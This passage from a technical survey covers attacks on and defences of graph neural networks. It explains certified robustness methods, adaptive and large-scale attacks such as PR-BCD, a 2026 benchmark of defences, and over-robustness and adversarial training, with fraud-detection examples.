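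With $R = -1$ and $S = 3$, an input of 1 gives an output of 1, but these conditions allow any output from 1 to 1.5. The method also lets features take fractional values. Finding the smallest margin is then a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. The relaxed problem includes every real attack and some impossible ones, so its minimum can't be higher than the true minimum.

The researchers also trained models to keep the worst-case margin large, on unlabelled nodes as well as labelled ones. They compared these models with ordinary GCNs for $Q = 12$:

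| | Citeseer | Cora-ML | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes certified, ordinary training | 17% | 54% | 15% |
| Nodes certified, robust training | 76% | 91% | 63% |
| Accuracy on unlabelled nodes, ordinary training | 67% | 83% | 86% |
| Accuracy on unlabelled nodes, robust training | 68% | 83% | 86% |

Robust training more than quadrupled the certified share on Citeseer without reducing accuracy. After ordinary training, the researchers found working attacks on two thirds of the nodes, and only about a sixth had neither a known attack nor a certificate. The certified share includes stable predictions that are wrong. The robust model classified about 71% of all Citeseer nodes correctly and had certificates for 76%, so at least 5% of nodes had certified predictions that were wrong.

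The calculation is cheap. With default settings, certifying a node takes roughly as much work as running the reduced network once per class.

### Bounding the output when links change

Links are harder, because changing one alters the paths along which information travels. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, found a way around this for models based on personalised PageRank. Such a model first scores each node from its own features alone, then averages these scores over the graph. The weights come from an imaginary random walker who starts at node $v$, follows a link with probability $\alpha$ at each step, and otherwise jumps back to $v$. The margin between classes $y$ and $c$ is

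$$m(v) = \sum_u \pi_v(u)\,\big(H_{u,y} - H_{u,c}\big)$$

where $H_{u,c}$ is node $u$'s own score for class $c$ and $\pi_v(u)$ is the share of time the walker spends at $u$. Changed links affect $\pi$ but not $H$. The attacker's task is therefore to steer the walker towards nodes that favour the wrong class.

If the budget limits only the number of changes at each node, an algorithm can find the worst case exactly. It picks the most damaging changes at every node, recalculates the walk, and repeats until it can do no more damage. With 10,000 links open to change, this took a few seconds. The algorithm proves for each node either that it is safe or that a particular changed graph changes its prediction. Adding a limit on the total number of changes makes the exact problem NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all cases efficiently, and the researchers computed a lower bound instead.

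Models were much easier to certify against deleted links than against a mix of deletions and additions. Lowering $\alpha$, which keeps the walker closer to its starting node, increased robustness and reduced accuracy by at most half a percentage point. The attack budget allowed up to $d - 11 + s$ link changes at a node with $d$ links, where $s$ is the attack strength, or none if that number was negative. At strength 5, an attacker could not change any links at nodes with six or fewer, so a high certified share at low strengths is less impressive.

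### Exact search over incomplete graphs

An ordinary GCN mixes links and features in every layer, so the PageRank method does not apply to it. Hojny and colleagues (2024) instead gave every uncertain link a variable that is 0 or 1 and used a mixed-integer solver, a general program for problems with yes-or-no choices, with bounds on each layer to narrow the search. Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, point out that exact verification still works only for very small GNNs, such as those with three layers. The problem is NP-complete even for a fixed GNN.

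Their own tool, Roblight, replaces the general solver with a quick test that is sometimes inconclusive. It represents all the allowed graphs as one incomplete graph, in which each pair of nodes is linked, unlinked or unknown. The test tries to show either that no completion within the budget changes the prediction or that one does. If it can show neither, the search picks an unknown pair and tests the graph both with and without that link.

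For account A and a budget of two changes, a simple version of the test could take the highest value that A might reach if the budget were ignored:

1. With all three pairs unknown, A could reach 5.5, so the test cannot decide.
2. Without the link A–D, A can reach only 2, which is safe.
3. With A–D, which uses one change, A could still reach 5.5, so the search has to settle A–B as well.
4. If A–B stays, A can reach at most 4.33, which is safe.
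5. If A–B goes, the budget is used up and A's value is 4.67, which is also safe.

Five tests are enough, whereas a full check would need seven graphs. The saving grows with the size of the graph, but the search is still exponential in the worst case. Lu and colleagues' tool handles added and deleted links in networks that combine information from neighbours by sum, average or maximum. They report that it performs significantly better than earlier exact methods.

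### Randomized smoothing

Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, run a GNN on many randomly altered copies of the graph and predict the class that gets the most votes. The proof uses only the votes, not the network's inner workings, so it works for any GNN.

Suppose the method deletes each link independently with probability 0.9 and adds none, and the winning class gets 80% of the votes on the clean graph. An attacker then adds $k$ links. In a share $0.9^k$ of the random copies, the method happens to delete all $k$ of them. Those copies look exactly like random copies of the clean graph, so the winning class still gets 80% of their votes. Even if it loses every other copy, its overall vote is at least

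$$0.8 \times 0.9^k$$

This is 0.52 for four added links and 0.47 for five. No other class can win while the vote stays above one half, so the certificate covers up to four added links.

The same noise gives more protection against deletions. If an attacker removes eight links, the method would have deleted those eight anyway in 43% of the clean graph's random copies ($0.9^8$). Other classes got 20% of all votes, so even if all of those votes came from that 43%, the winning class would keep 23 of the 43 percentage points, or 54%.

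| Links changed | Lowest possible vote, links added | Lowest possible vote, links deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 9 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

A certificate for deletions is useful even when attackers mostly add links. If the graph contains up to eight forged links, deleting them would restore the clean graph, so the proof guarantees the same prediction on the clean graph. This assumes that the forged links did not affect training.

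Nobody can compute the vote exactly, because a graph with 8,000 links has $2^{8000}$ possible copies under this noise. Bojchevski and colleagues drew a million copies and used a lower limit on the true vote that holds with 99% confidence. If the winning class gets 80% of the votes, a million copies give a limit of 0.799, and the certificate covers four added links. The same share of only 500 copies lowers the limit to about 0.75 and the certificate to three links. Because each node's certificate has a 1% risk of error, up to ten in 1,000 could be expected to be wrong.

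The larger drawback is reduced accuracy. When the method deletes nine links in ten, a node with six links, about the average in Cora-ML, loses all of them in 53% of the copies. The vote then depends heavily on the node's own features. Deleting fewer links keeps more of the graph but weakens the guarantee. If the method deleted only 40% of the links, even a unanimous vote could not certify a prediction against a single added link, since $1 \times 0.4$ is below one half. In tests on Cora-ML, the smoothed GCN became less accurate as the noise in the links increased. Noise in the features reduced accuracy by at most two percentage points.

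The main advance was to add and delete entries with different probabilities, whereas earlier methods flipped every entry with the same probability. On Cora-ML, flipping 1% of all node pairs would add about 28 random links per node, outnumbering the real ones. For features, deleting 60% of those present and adding 1% of those absent certified predictions against an average of ten deletions or 3.4 additions, compared with two of either when both probabilities were 10%.

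Certifying all of Cora-ML's test nodes took under 25 minutes, or about half a second per node. The older PageRank certificate took more than 12 hours when the attacker could add links under a total budget. Bojchevski and colleagues still concluded that none of the graph models was really robust, especially to changed links, and that added links were the hardest case. The certificate applies only to the prediction made by the vote, so a bank that runs the GNN once on the original graph to save time has no guarantee.

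### One attacker and many nodes

All these methods check nodes one at a time, so they can overstate what an attacker can do. Suppose an attacker can add only one link, and each of ten nodes has a different link that would change its prediction without affecting the other nodes. None of the ten gets a certificate, but the attacker must choose a single graph and so can change only one of the predictions.

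A collective certificate counts how many predictions can fail at once. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (2024) does this for attackers who insert new nodes. Computing the exact count is NP-hard, so the method relaxes the problem to a linear program, and it certifies a much larger share of predictions than node-by-node proofs do. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) derives both collective and node-by-node guarantees for GCNs by tracking the range of possible values through the network. The collective figure is more useful to a bank that cares about total losses than to the owner of a single account, because it does not show which predictions will hold.

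### Poisoned features and wrong labels

The proofs so far cover only evasion. A proof against poisoning has to hold for every model that the changed training data could produce.

*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) introduced QPCert, a method for proving that a limited change to node features cannot alter a prediction, even if the model is retrained on the changed data. The method analyses infinitely wide networks. With a suitable loss, such a network makes the same predictions as a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. The solution of a support vector machine satisfies known conditions, so the researchers could represent the retrained model as constraints in a mixed-integer program. QPCert covers attackers who change the features of some nodes before training, and backdoor attacks,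 in which the attacker also changes the features of the test node.

The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of labelled nodes, $m$. The program has $(m+1)^2 + 5m$ variables, of which $2m$ are binary. The main tests used two-class graphs with 1,235 and 4,660 nodes but only 20 labelled nodes each, which gives 541 variables, 40 of them binary. Even when the attacker could alter every labelled node, QPCert certified some correct predictions, and all the GNNs had higher certified accuracy than a network that ignored the links. On CSBM graphs, extra links helped against small feature changes but hurt against large ones.

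QPCert's weak point is that it assumes an infinitely wide network. For a real network whose narrowest layer has $h$ units, the outputs differ from those of the infinite network by an amount that shrinks like $\ln h / \sqrt{h}$. This ratio is 0.52 for 64 units, a common size in these studies, and 0.09 for 10,000. The guarantee therefore holds with high probability only for very wide networks. QPCert's bounds are also loose for larger changes, where they may fail to certify many safe nodes.

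*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) extends the same approach to wrong training labels, such as those caused by unreported fraud. Its certificates are exact for infinitely wide networks, and graph structure again improved robustness. The certificates scale only to graphs about the size of Cora-ML or Citeseer and at most 100 to 200 training labels.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

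In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) certify ordinary GNNs with a simpler argument. They divide the training labels into groups, train a separate GNN on each group, and combine the GNNs' predictions by vote. A wrong label can enter only one group, so it can change only one vote. If 60 of 80 GNNs predict "honest" and 20 predict "fraudulent", 19 wrong labels could at worst make the vote 41 to 39, leaving the prediction unchanged. The result holds with certainty for any GNN design.

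More groups allow a larger budget but leave less data in each. Image datasets can be large enough for many groups. With 50,000 training images in 1,000 groups, an earlier method reached 50% certified accuracy against 392 wrong labels. When 40% of Cora-ML's nodes are labelled, 281 groups have about four labels each, too few to cover its seven classes. Even with 80 groups, the vote was only about 40% accurate, while a single GCN trained on all the labels reached 79%.

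The researchers made up for the shortage of labels with pseudo-labels, which are a model's own predictions used as if they were true labels. In each group, they first spread the few labels along the links, then trained a GNN and added its most confident predictions. This brought the vote's accuracy back to around 80%. For poisoned links, they divided the links into groups instead and added artificial links between nodes that seemed to share a class.

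A certificate against changed links is also useful only if its certified accuracy is at least as high as the plain accuracy of a neural network that ignores links. Changing links cannot affect such a network, so its plain accuracy is also its certified accuracy, and the user could get it by dropping the graph. On Cora-ML, splitting the links into 800 groups without adding artificial ones gave accuracy below that level even before an attack. Gosch and colleagues make the same criticism of PGNNCert, the method in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025). PGNNCert covers a far broader threat, arbitrary changes to nodes, features and links in the training data, but its certified accuracy for links fell below that of a network that doesn't use them.

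Their own method relies on homophily to create pseudo-labels and artificial links, so it suits citation networks better than marketplaces where buyers deal with sellers. The pseudo-label version works on much larger graphs, such as the citation network ogbn-arxiv, but the artificial-link version does not, because finding good links takes too much computation.

### Arbitrary changes and uncertain measurements

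Real attackers are unlikely to make only one type of change. A fraudster who controls an account can alter its details, payments and contacts. *AGNNCert* (2025) covers any mix of changes to nodes, links and features after training, for both node and graph classification. It divides the graph into parts and uses the limited reach of message passing to bound the effect of each change. It uses no random sampling, so the guarantee holds with certainty. The paper describes almost all earlier certified defences as less than fully certain. This is true of smoothing, but the 2019 bounds are also certain, though they apply only to particular models. The tests included a real dataset of software vulnerabilities, which is a useful addition to the usual citation networks.

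Input errors can occur without an attacker. A sensor on a power line has limited precision, so a range of likely values describes its reading better than one number. Chernikova, Laber and colleagues carry this uncertainty through the network in *Robustness and Generalization in Uncertainty-Aware Message Passing Neural Networks*. In the simplest case, averaging three readings whose independent errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 gives a result with a standard deviation of 0.17. For non-linear steps, they approximate the function with a polynomial. They use the resulting distribution of outputs to derive a probabilistic certificate for feature changes of limited total size, measured as the square root of the summed squares. The certificate's reliability depends partly on how closely the polynomial matches the real function.

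### Why certificates do not cover dataset shift

A target graph usually differs from the source graph by far more than any of these budgets allows. In the CSBM example with 1,000 nodes and an average degree of 10, the graph has about 5,000 links. Lowering the homophily from 0.8 to 0.5 means deleting about 1,500 links within classes and adding as many between classes, so a certificate for four added links does not cover the change. If the target graph describes different people, as when a model moves from LinkedIn to Instagram, the changes cannot even be counted, because no node in one graph corresponds to a node in the other.

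A larger budget does not solve the problem. To certify a prediction against 1,500 links added anywhere in that graph, random deletion would have to remove 99.95% of all links, even with a unanimous vote, leaving about two of the original 5,000 in each copy.

A certificate can cover some gradual change in one graph. If an account gains three payments to existing customers, a certificate that covers up to four added links still holds, provided that nothing else changes within the GNN's reach and the bank has not retrained the model.

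Developers can also compute new certificates on the target graph, because the proofs use the predicted class rather than the true label. These certificates would show that the predictions are stable, but not that they are correct. For example, if fraudsters have begun to pay honest customers, the model could label a fraudster as honest, and the certificate for that prediction could still be valid.

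## Stronger attacks and fairer tests of the defences (2022 to 2026)

A certificate gives a lower bound on a model's robustness, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. GCN-Jaccard, Pro-GNN and GNNGuard were published without certificates, so the evidence for their robustness was that attacks on them had failed. Nearly all of those attacks were designed against an undefended GCN.

Research on image classifiers had already shown that such tests can be misleading. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting manipulated images, and a year later Athalye and colleagues broke seven of the nine defences they studied. Image researchers have since treated adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, as the proper test.

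### Seven defences under adaptive attack

In a late 2022 conference paper, *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic and colleagues brought this test to graphs. They sorted 49 published defences into categories and chose seven, usually the most cited in each category. They chose them before running any experiments and reported all seven results, so they could not have picked only the weak ones.

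Four of the seven were GCN-Jaccard, GCN-SVD, Pro-GNN and GNNGuard. The others were:

- RGCN, which represents each node by a bell-shaped distribution and gives less weight to uncertain values
- GRAND, which blanks out random features during training and rewards the model for making the same prediction each time
- Soft-Median-GDC, which replaces the average over neighbours with a softened median, much as the Soft Medoid does

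The attacker knew the model, its weights, the data and the defence, and could change only links. Each defence needed its own attack. For GCN-Jaccard, the attack only had to avoid links that the filter would delete, and a first working version took about half an hour.

GCN-SVD took three days. Its low-rank step gives unstable gradients, so the attacker cannot tell which links to change. Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced that step, during the search only, with an approximation:

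$$\text{LowRank}(A + \delta A) \approx \text{LowRank}(A) + \delta A \circ W(A)$$

Here $\delta A$ contains the attacker's changes, and $\circ$ multiplies two tables entry by entry. The weights $W(A)$ measure how well each possible link fits the strong patterns that the defence keeps. The attacker can therefore use the budget on links that the filter will keep, many of which lead to high-degree nodes. The researchers tested the complete defence on the resulting graph. Changing 2% of the links in Cora-ML lowered the defence's accuracy to below 24%.

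Attacking Pro-GNN successfully required combining several techniques. The first attacks worked only if the developer trained the model from the same random starting point as the attacker's copy. The researchers therefore trained several copies from different starting points and used a randomly chosen one at each step of the search for an attack.

The attacker also needs a good measure of success. Many earlier attacks maximised the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true class. Suppose that, with two classes, a model gives one node's true class a probability of 0.01 and another's 0.6. Lowering the first to 0.0001 adds 4.6 to the cross-entropy but changes no prediction. Lowering the second to 0.4 flips a prediction but adds only 0.4. An attack on the whole graph can therefore waste its budget on nodes that the model already misclassifies.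 One remedy is to maximise

$$-\sum_v \tanh\big(z_{v,y} - \max_{c \neq y} z_{v,c}\big)$$

where $z_{v,y}$ is the model's score for the true class of node $v$. The function $\tanh$ flattens out for large positive and negative values. The useless change now adds 0.0002, and the useful one adds 0.77.

### How much robustness was left

To compare defences without picking one budget, Mujkanovic and colleagues measured an area. For attacks on the whole graph, it is

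$$\int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\, db$$

Here $c(b)$ is the lowest accuracy any of their attacks achieved with budget $b$, and $a_{\text{MLP}}$ is the accuracy of an ordinary neural network that ignores links. The two are equal at budget $b_0$, and beyond it a user would get higher accuracy by discarding the graph. For attacks on single nodes, they measured the area under the curve of targets still classified correctly.

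These areas were on average 40% smaller under adaptive attacks than under attacks transferred from a GCN. This is a relative reduction in a summary measure, not a 40-point drop in accuracy. Almost half the defences were less robust than an undefended GCN, and most of the others were about equally robust. GRAND and the softened median kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than originally reported.

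The researchers tuned both the defences and the undefended GCN to withstand adaptive attacks better without losing accuracy on clean graphs, so poor settings do not explain the result.

The defences also had different weak points. Deleting links was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. For GNNGuard, a likely reason is that its similarity filter can remove forged links but cannot restore deleted ones. When the researchers tried each attack on the other models, the attack designed for a given model did the most harm in 15 of 16 cases.

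They published their changed graphs as a quick test for new defences. A defence that fails on any of these graphs is not robust in the worst case, but passing is only weak evidence of robustness. GCN-SVD would have passed part of the test if the collection had left out the graphs made to attack it.

*GPromptShield* (2026) gives a general explanation for these failures. Most defences rely on one property that separates forged links from genuine ones, such as low similarity, and an attacker can search only for forged links that lack it. The paper describes an alternative by Li and colleagues, who train a detector on forged links generated by an attack. This removes the need to choose a property by hand, but the detector could still miss forged links from attacks unlike those it was trained on.

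The main tests used only Cora-ML and Citeseer, and the ranking of the defences differed between the two. GRAND, for instance, did better on Citeseer. The result therefore shows that the reported robustness was too high on the graphs where researchers had developed most of these defences, but it is weaker evidence about other graphs.

### Attacking large graphs in random blocks

The tests used small graphs partly because some attacks need too much memory on large ones. Projected gradient descent (PGD), one of the main attacks in the 2022 tests, gives every pair of nodes a probability of being changed and optimises all the probabilities together. The citation network ogbn-arxiv has 169,343 nodes, which form about 14 billion pairs, and a full table of its links takes more than 100 gigabytes of memory.

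In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021), Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues introduced an attack that handles a small random block of pairs at a time. Its full name is projected randomized block coordinate descent, or PR-BCD. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random block of node pairs, and give each pair a probability of being changed.
2. Use the gradient to raise the probabilities of the more harmful changes.
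3. Adjust the probabilities so that they add up to no more than the budget.
4. Keep the promising pairs, replace the rest of the block with new random pairs, and repeat.
5. Draw several sets of changes from the final probabilities, and use the most harmful set.

Suppose the budget is two changes and four pairs have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. These add up to 2.6, so step 3 subtracts 0.15 from each, leaving 0.75, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.05, which brings the expected number of changes to two. A single draw could still contain three, so the attacker has to discard draws that exceed the budget.

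The extra memory PR-BCD needs depends on the size of the block, not the size of the graph. According to *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods* (2023), Geisler and colleagues applied PR-BCD to graphs of up to 100 million nodes. A greedy version, GR-BCD, makes the changes with the largest gradients in each block and can use even smaller blocks. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) uses PR-BCD for poisoning too, so that these attacks can reach larger graphs.

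PR-BCD's search is incomplete. A block of one million node pairs covers only 0.007% of the pairs in ogbn-arxiv, and most pairs may never enter a block. On small graphs, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues found that PR-BCD did about as well as a search over all pairs, and sometimes better. Block size mattered more on larger graphs. If PR-BCD fails on a very large graph, it may be because the block was too small.

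### A common test for attacks and defences

Stronger attacks do not help much if every paper tests them differently. The *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (2021) was an early attempt at a common standard, with fixed scenarios, graphs of several sizes and public leaderboards. It focused on evasion attacks against whole graphs, and Mujkanovic and colleagues noted that it included only transferred attacks. A high ranking therefore did not show that a defence could withstand an attacker who knew how it worked.

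Ngo and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in 2026, training 453,461 models. They compared six published attacks and a simple baseline of their own. The abstract gives the number of defences as eight, but nine are listed in the paper. They used six graphs: the citation networks Cora, Citeseer, PubMed and ogbn-arxiv, and two networks of Wikipedia pages with low homophily, Chameleon and Squirrel.

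The researchers used about 354,500 of the training runs for model selection. For each of five random splits of the data, they tried many settings for every model and kept those with the best results on separate validation nodes. They did the same for the attacker's stand-in model. Many earlier studies had attacked a GNN with fixed settings, though a real developer would probably have tuned them.

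This tuning changed the measured success of attacks by an average of five percentage points, and sometimes by far more. On Cora and Citeseer, the success rate of SGA, a poisoning attack, was about 15 points higher against a tuned GIN, another common GNN, than against an untuned one. Choosing the settings with the best clean accuracy can therefore make a model easier to attack, although on PubMed tuning sometimes had the opposite effect.

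The table shows the share of targets on Cora that each attack misled by changing one edge:

| Attack | GCN, evasion | GNNGuard, evasion | GCN, poisoning | GNNGuard, poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 29.6% | 6.8% | 33.5% | 7.5% |
| FGA | 27.9% | 6.7% | 30.0% | 7.5% |
| PGD | 29.3% | 6.8% | 31.7% | 6.9% |
| PR-BCD | 32.1% | 8.1% | 32.8% | 8.9% |
| SGA | 26.3% | 8.4% | 29.3% | 9.6% |
| GOttack | 28.5% | 8.4% | 33.3% | 10.3% |
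| L¹D-RND (baseline) | 13.2% | 6.3% | 15.5% | 6.9% |

FGA follows the largest gradient, SGA searches only near the target, and GOttack uses nodes' structural positions to narrow the search. Four of the five researchers had proposed GOttack in 2025, but Nettack did better overall on the smaller citation networks. Against GNNGuard, the attacks' results differ by less than the variation between runs, so the table does not show which attack is best.

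The other defences protected much less. These are averages over all seven attacks, over evasion and poisoning, and over Cora, Citeseer and PubMed:

| Defence | Targets misled, one edge | Targets misled, five edges |
|---|---|---|
| RGCN | 28.8% | 55.6% |
| GCN-Jaccard | 24.8% | 50.9% |
| ElasticGNN | 23.4% | 43.9% |
| GCORN | 21.1% | 34.9% |
| GRAND | 20.3% | 40.9% |
| GARNET | 18.9% | 45.2% |
| RUNG | 18.8% | 33.2% |
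| GNNGuard | 5.5% | 17.6% |

GCORN and RUNG were too slow to finish on PubMed, so their averages cover only two graphs. For an undefended GCN, the one-edge average is about 29%, and the five-edge average for poisoning is 56%. Compared with this baseline, RGCN gave almost no protection and GCN-Jaccard gave little, even though the attackers did not adapt to either defence. This result supports the 2022 finding that several well-known defences do little.

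### Which nodes the attacker chooses

Unlike Nettack's usual test, the benchmark deliberately included the nodes with the highest and lowest degrees. This lowered the measured success of attacks by 9.8 points on average and by about 15 points on PubMed.

On Cora, the share of misled nodes fell from 88% at degree 1 to 61% at degree 5, 31% at degree 10 and 6% at degree 14, averaged over undefended models and three strong evasion attacks. Ngo and colleagues conclude that earlier tests overstated how fragile GNNs are, especially for real networks in which nodes have many links.

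That conclusion depends on how the attack budget is set. They allowed one to five changed edges for every node, which is a small share of the links of a node that has 100. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead set the budget as a share of the target's degree, up to 200%, and found that the number of changes needed usually grew in proportion to degree. Both results are consistent with averaging over neighbours. High degree protects an account if each forged payment is costly or risky for the fraudster, but much less if the fraudster can make hundreds of payments cheaply.

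### A nearly random attack

The baseline, L¹D-RND, decides at random whether to add or remove a link. To add one, it samples nodes at random and links the target to the one with the highest degree. To remove one, it samples the target's neighbours and cuts the link to the one with the largest total feature values in its neighbourhood. It uses no gradients or stand-in model. Attacking 50 nodes on Cora took 0.2 seconds, compared with 20 seconds for Nettack and 159 for PR-BCD.

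On an undefended GCN, L¹D-RND was the weakest of the seven attacks on the smaller citation networks, but on GRAND it was the strongest in 26 of 30 settings. By changing five edges after training, it misled GRAND on 72% of the targets on Cora, compared with 32% for the GCN. Even five random changes misled GRAND on 45%, compared with 30% for the GCN.

A defence can thus withstand sophisticated attacks and still do worse against crude ones than an undefended model. Ngo and colleagues suggest that links to high-degree nodes cause much of the harm, and that defences may be suited only to the patterns left by optimised attacks. GRAND's design may add to the problem. It averages over several steps of the graph, so a single link to a high-degree node can bring in information from many unrelated nodes.

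### When a perfect score is misleading

On Chameleon, no attack changed any of GNNGuard's predictions for the targets. GNNGuard relies on linked nodes being similar, and it had deleted every edge in the graph, so changing links could have no effect.

The benchmark's measure counts only targets that the model classified correctly before the attack, so a model that has become much less accurate can still score perfectly. A fair comparison would also report accuracy on the clean graph and the accuracy of a network that ignores links, as Mujkanovic's area measure does.

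The Wikipedia networks also show that testing with only one attack can make a vulnerable model look nearly immune. With one changed edge on Squirrel, Nettack misled an undefended GCN on only 1.9% of targets, while PR-BCD misled it on 69.9%.

Large graphs remained an obstacle. On ogbn-arxiv, only SGA, PR-BCD and the baseline finished within the 120-hour limit. Nettack needed about 21 minutes per target for a single change, compared with about 13 seconds for PR-BCD. SGA misled a GCN on 36.7% of targets with one edge change and 58.7% with five. The researchers tested no defences on ogbn-arxiv, so the benchmark's defence results cover only graphs of fewer than 20,000 nodes.

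### Does the benchmark rehabilitate GNNGuard?

GNNGuard was one of the seven defences that lost much of their apparent robustness in 2022, yet it was by far the best defence on citation networks in the 2026 benchmark. The two results are compatible because the attackers knew different things. No attacker in the benchmark took GNNGuard's filter into account. Ngo and colleagues excluded attacks tailored to a defence's core mechanism, arguing that neither side usually knows the other's method.

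They did run an adaptive version of PR-BCD, but only against ElasticGNN and RGCN, and they describe its results as only marginally different from those of the transferred version. The RGCN figures suggest that the adaptive attack was weak, rather than that knowing the defence hardly helps. With two edges changed after training on Cora, the adaptive version misled RGCN on 49.3% of targets and the transferred version on 58.0%. An attacker who knows the defence can also use the transferred changes, so a well-designed adaptive attack should do at least as well. Mujkanovic and colleagues had warned that simply running a gradient attack on a defended model may not be enough, because parts of the defence can spoil the gradients.

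GNNGuard's low figures are therefore good evidence that it protects citation networks against a few changes by someone who does not know about the filter. They are also relevant to accidental errors, which are not targeted at a filter's weaknesses. They are weak evidence that it would protect against a fraudster who can learn how the detector works.

A developer can test that case without gradients. Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked single nodes with a greedy search that tries every possible link change next to the target or its neighbours, runs the defended model each time and keeps the most harmful change. The search works on any defence and was usually their strongest attack on single nodes.

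## Realistic perturbations and training against them (2019 to 2026)

An attack budget limits how much of a graph may change, but changes within that limit can still alter the correct answer. If a paper in a citation graph has only two links and an attacker replaces both, the graph may contain little evidence of the paper's original topic. Developers therefore have to decide which perturbations a model should ignore before they train it.

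Nettack was designed to keep its changes unnoticeable by preserving the distribution of node degrees. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues pointed out in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) that this is not enough, because an attacker can rewire the whole graph without changing any node's degree by repeatedly swapping the endpoints of two links.

### Changes that alter the right answer

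Gosch and colleagues used CSBM graphs, for which they could calculate the best possible classifier. Each graph had 1,000 nodes in two classes, with link probabilities of 0.63% within a class and 0.15% between classes. These probabilities give a node about as many links of each kind as in Cora. The researchers added one new node at a time, and the models had to predict its class.

Each neighbour multiplies the odds in favour of its own class by 0.63/0.15, or 4.2. A typical node has three neighbours in its own class and one in the other, so the odds for its class, ignoring features, are $4.2^2$, or about 18 to 1. Two added links to the other class make the odds even, and a third makes them 4.2 to 1 in favour of the other class. A model that still predicts the original class after the third link is predicting the less likely class.

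The table shows how often added links changed the class that the best classifier chose. $K$ is the distance between the two classes' average features, in standard deviations.

| | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible accuracy, features only | 59.0% | 68.4% | 83.4% | 92.6% | 99.3% |
| Best possible accuracy, features and links | 90.3% | 91.7% | 94.7% | 97.4% | 99.8% |
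| Nodes that change class, 1 link added | 11.2% | 9.1% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| Nodes that change class, 3 links added | 53.8% | 46.8% | 28.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| Nodes that change class, degree + 2 links added | 100% | 99.4% | 80.5% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

The last row uses the budget from Nettack's main test. When features are weak, that budget is large enough to change the right answer for almost every node.

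This led Gosch and colleagues to separate two kinds of error. Let $f$ be the model and $g$ the best classifier, and suppose that they agree on the clean graph $G$. A changed graph $G'$ is

- adversarial if $g(G') = g(G)$ but $f(G') \neq f(G)$, so the model changes its prediction when it should not
- over-robust if $g(G') \neq g(G)$ but $f(G') = f(G)$, so the model keeps its prediction when it should change it

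A model that calls every account honest has no adversarial examples, because its predictions never change. It can have many over-robust ones.

The definition fits some real cases better than others. If a criminal takes over an honest account and starts paying other criminals, the new payments are genuine evidence, and the model should change its prediction. If a fraudster pays honest customers for cover, the account is still fraudulent, and the model should ignore those payments. The CSBM calculation would count both as changes of class, because it assumes that every link arose in the normal way. A developer therefore needs to know what causes links to change, as well as how many change.

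### How much robustness is over-robustness

To measure the effect, Gosch and colleagues counted how many changes each prediction withstood, divided by the node's degree and averaged over nodes. They then repeated the count, stopping at the point where the right answer changed:

$$R^{\text{over}} = 1 - \frac{R(f, g)}{R(f)}$$

Here $R(f)$ is the ordinary measure, and $R(f,g)$ stops counting once the right answer changes. Suppose a model withstands four changes to a node with four links, but the right answer changes at the third. Only the first two changes count towards $R(f,g)$, so half the measured robustness is over-robustness.

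With $K = 0.5$ and a budget equal to each node's degree, 30.3% of a GCN's robustness was over-robustness under a deliberately weak attack that linked each target to the nodes of the other class with the most similar features. Under Nettack, the share was 11.4%. All the GNNs tested were considerably over-robust whenever the links carried useful information.

Adding label propagation to the GCN's output lowered the share from 30.3% to 20.9% without reducing accuracy. Label propagation is an older method that spreads known labels along links. An ordinary GNN uses known labels to set its weights but not when making a prediction, so it misses some of the evidence that a new link provides.

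Most comparisons between models still hold after the correction. The models' ranking stayed the same under strong attacks but could change considerably under weak ones. Gosch and colleagues also proved that robustness does not have to reduce accuracy when a model classifies one new node, because the best classifier makes neither kind of error. They did not prove that a GNN can represent that classifier.

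On real graphs, the best classifier is unknown. In Cora-ML, the median GCN prediction for a paper with one link stayed the same even after the weak attack added more than ten links. This looks like over-robustness, but nobody can confirm it without knowing at what point the added links changed the evidence for the paper's topic.

### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training looks for weights that do well on the most harmful graph within the budget:

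$$\min_\theta \ \max_{G' \in \mathcal{B}(G)} \ \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(f_\theta(G')_i,\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{B}(G)$ is the set of allowed graphs, $m$ is the number of labelled nodes and $\ell$ is the error on one node. This problem is too hard to solve exactly, so the developer repeatedly attacks the current model and then adjusts its weights to reduce the error on the attacked graph. This training is meant to help the model withstand evasion attacks.

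Adversarial training is among the few lasting defences for image classifiers. Xu and colleagues reported gains from it on graphs in 2019, but Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that these came mostly from self-training, which the earlier work had also used. In self-training, a first model gives pseudo-labels to the unlabelled nodes and a second model trains on them. This alone produced most of the improvement on Cora. Adversarial training without self-training could even make a GCN less robust.

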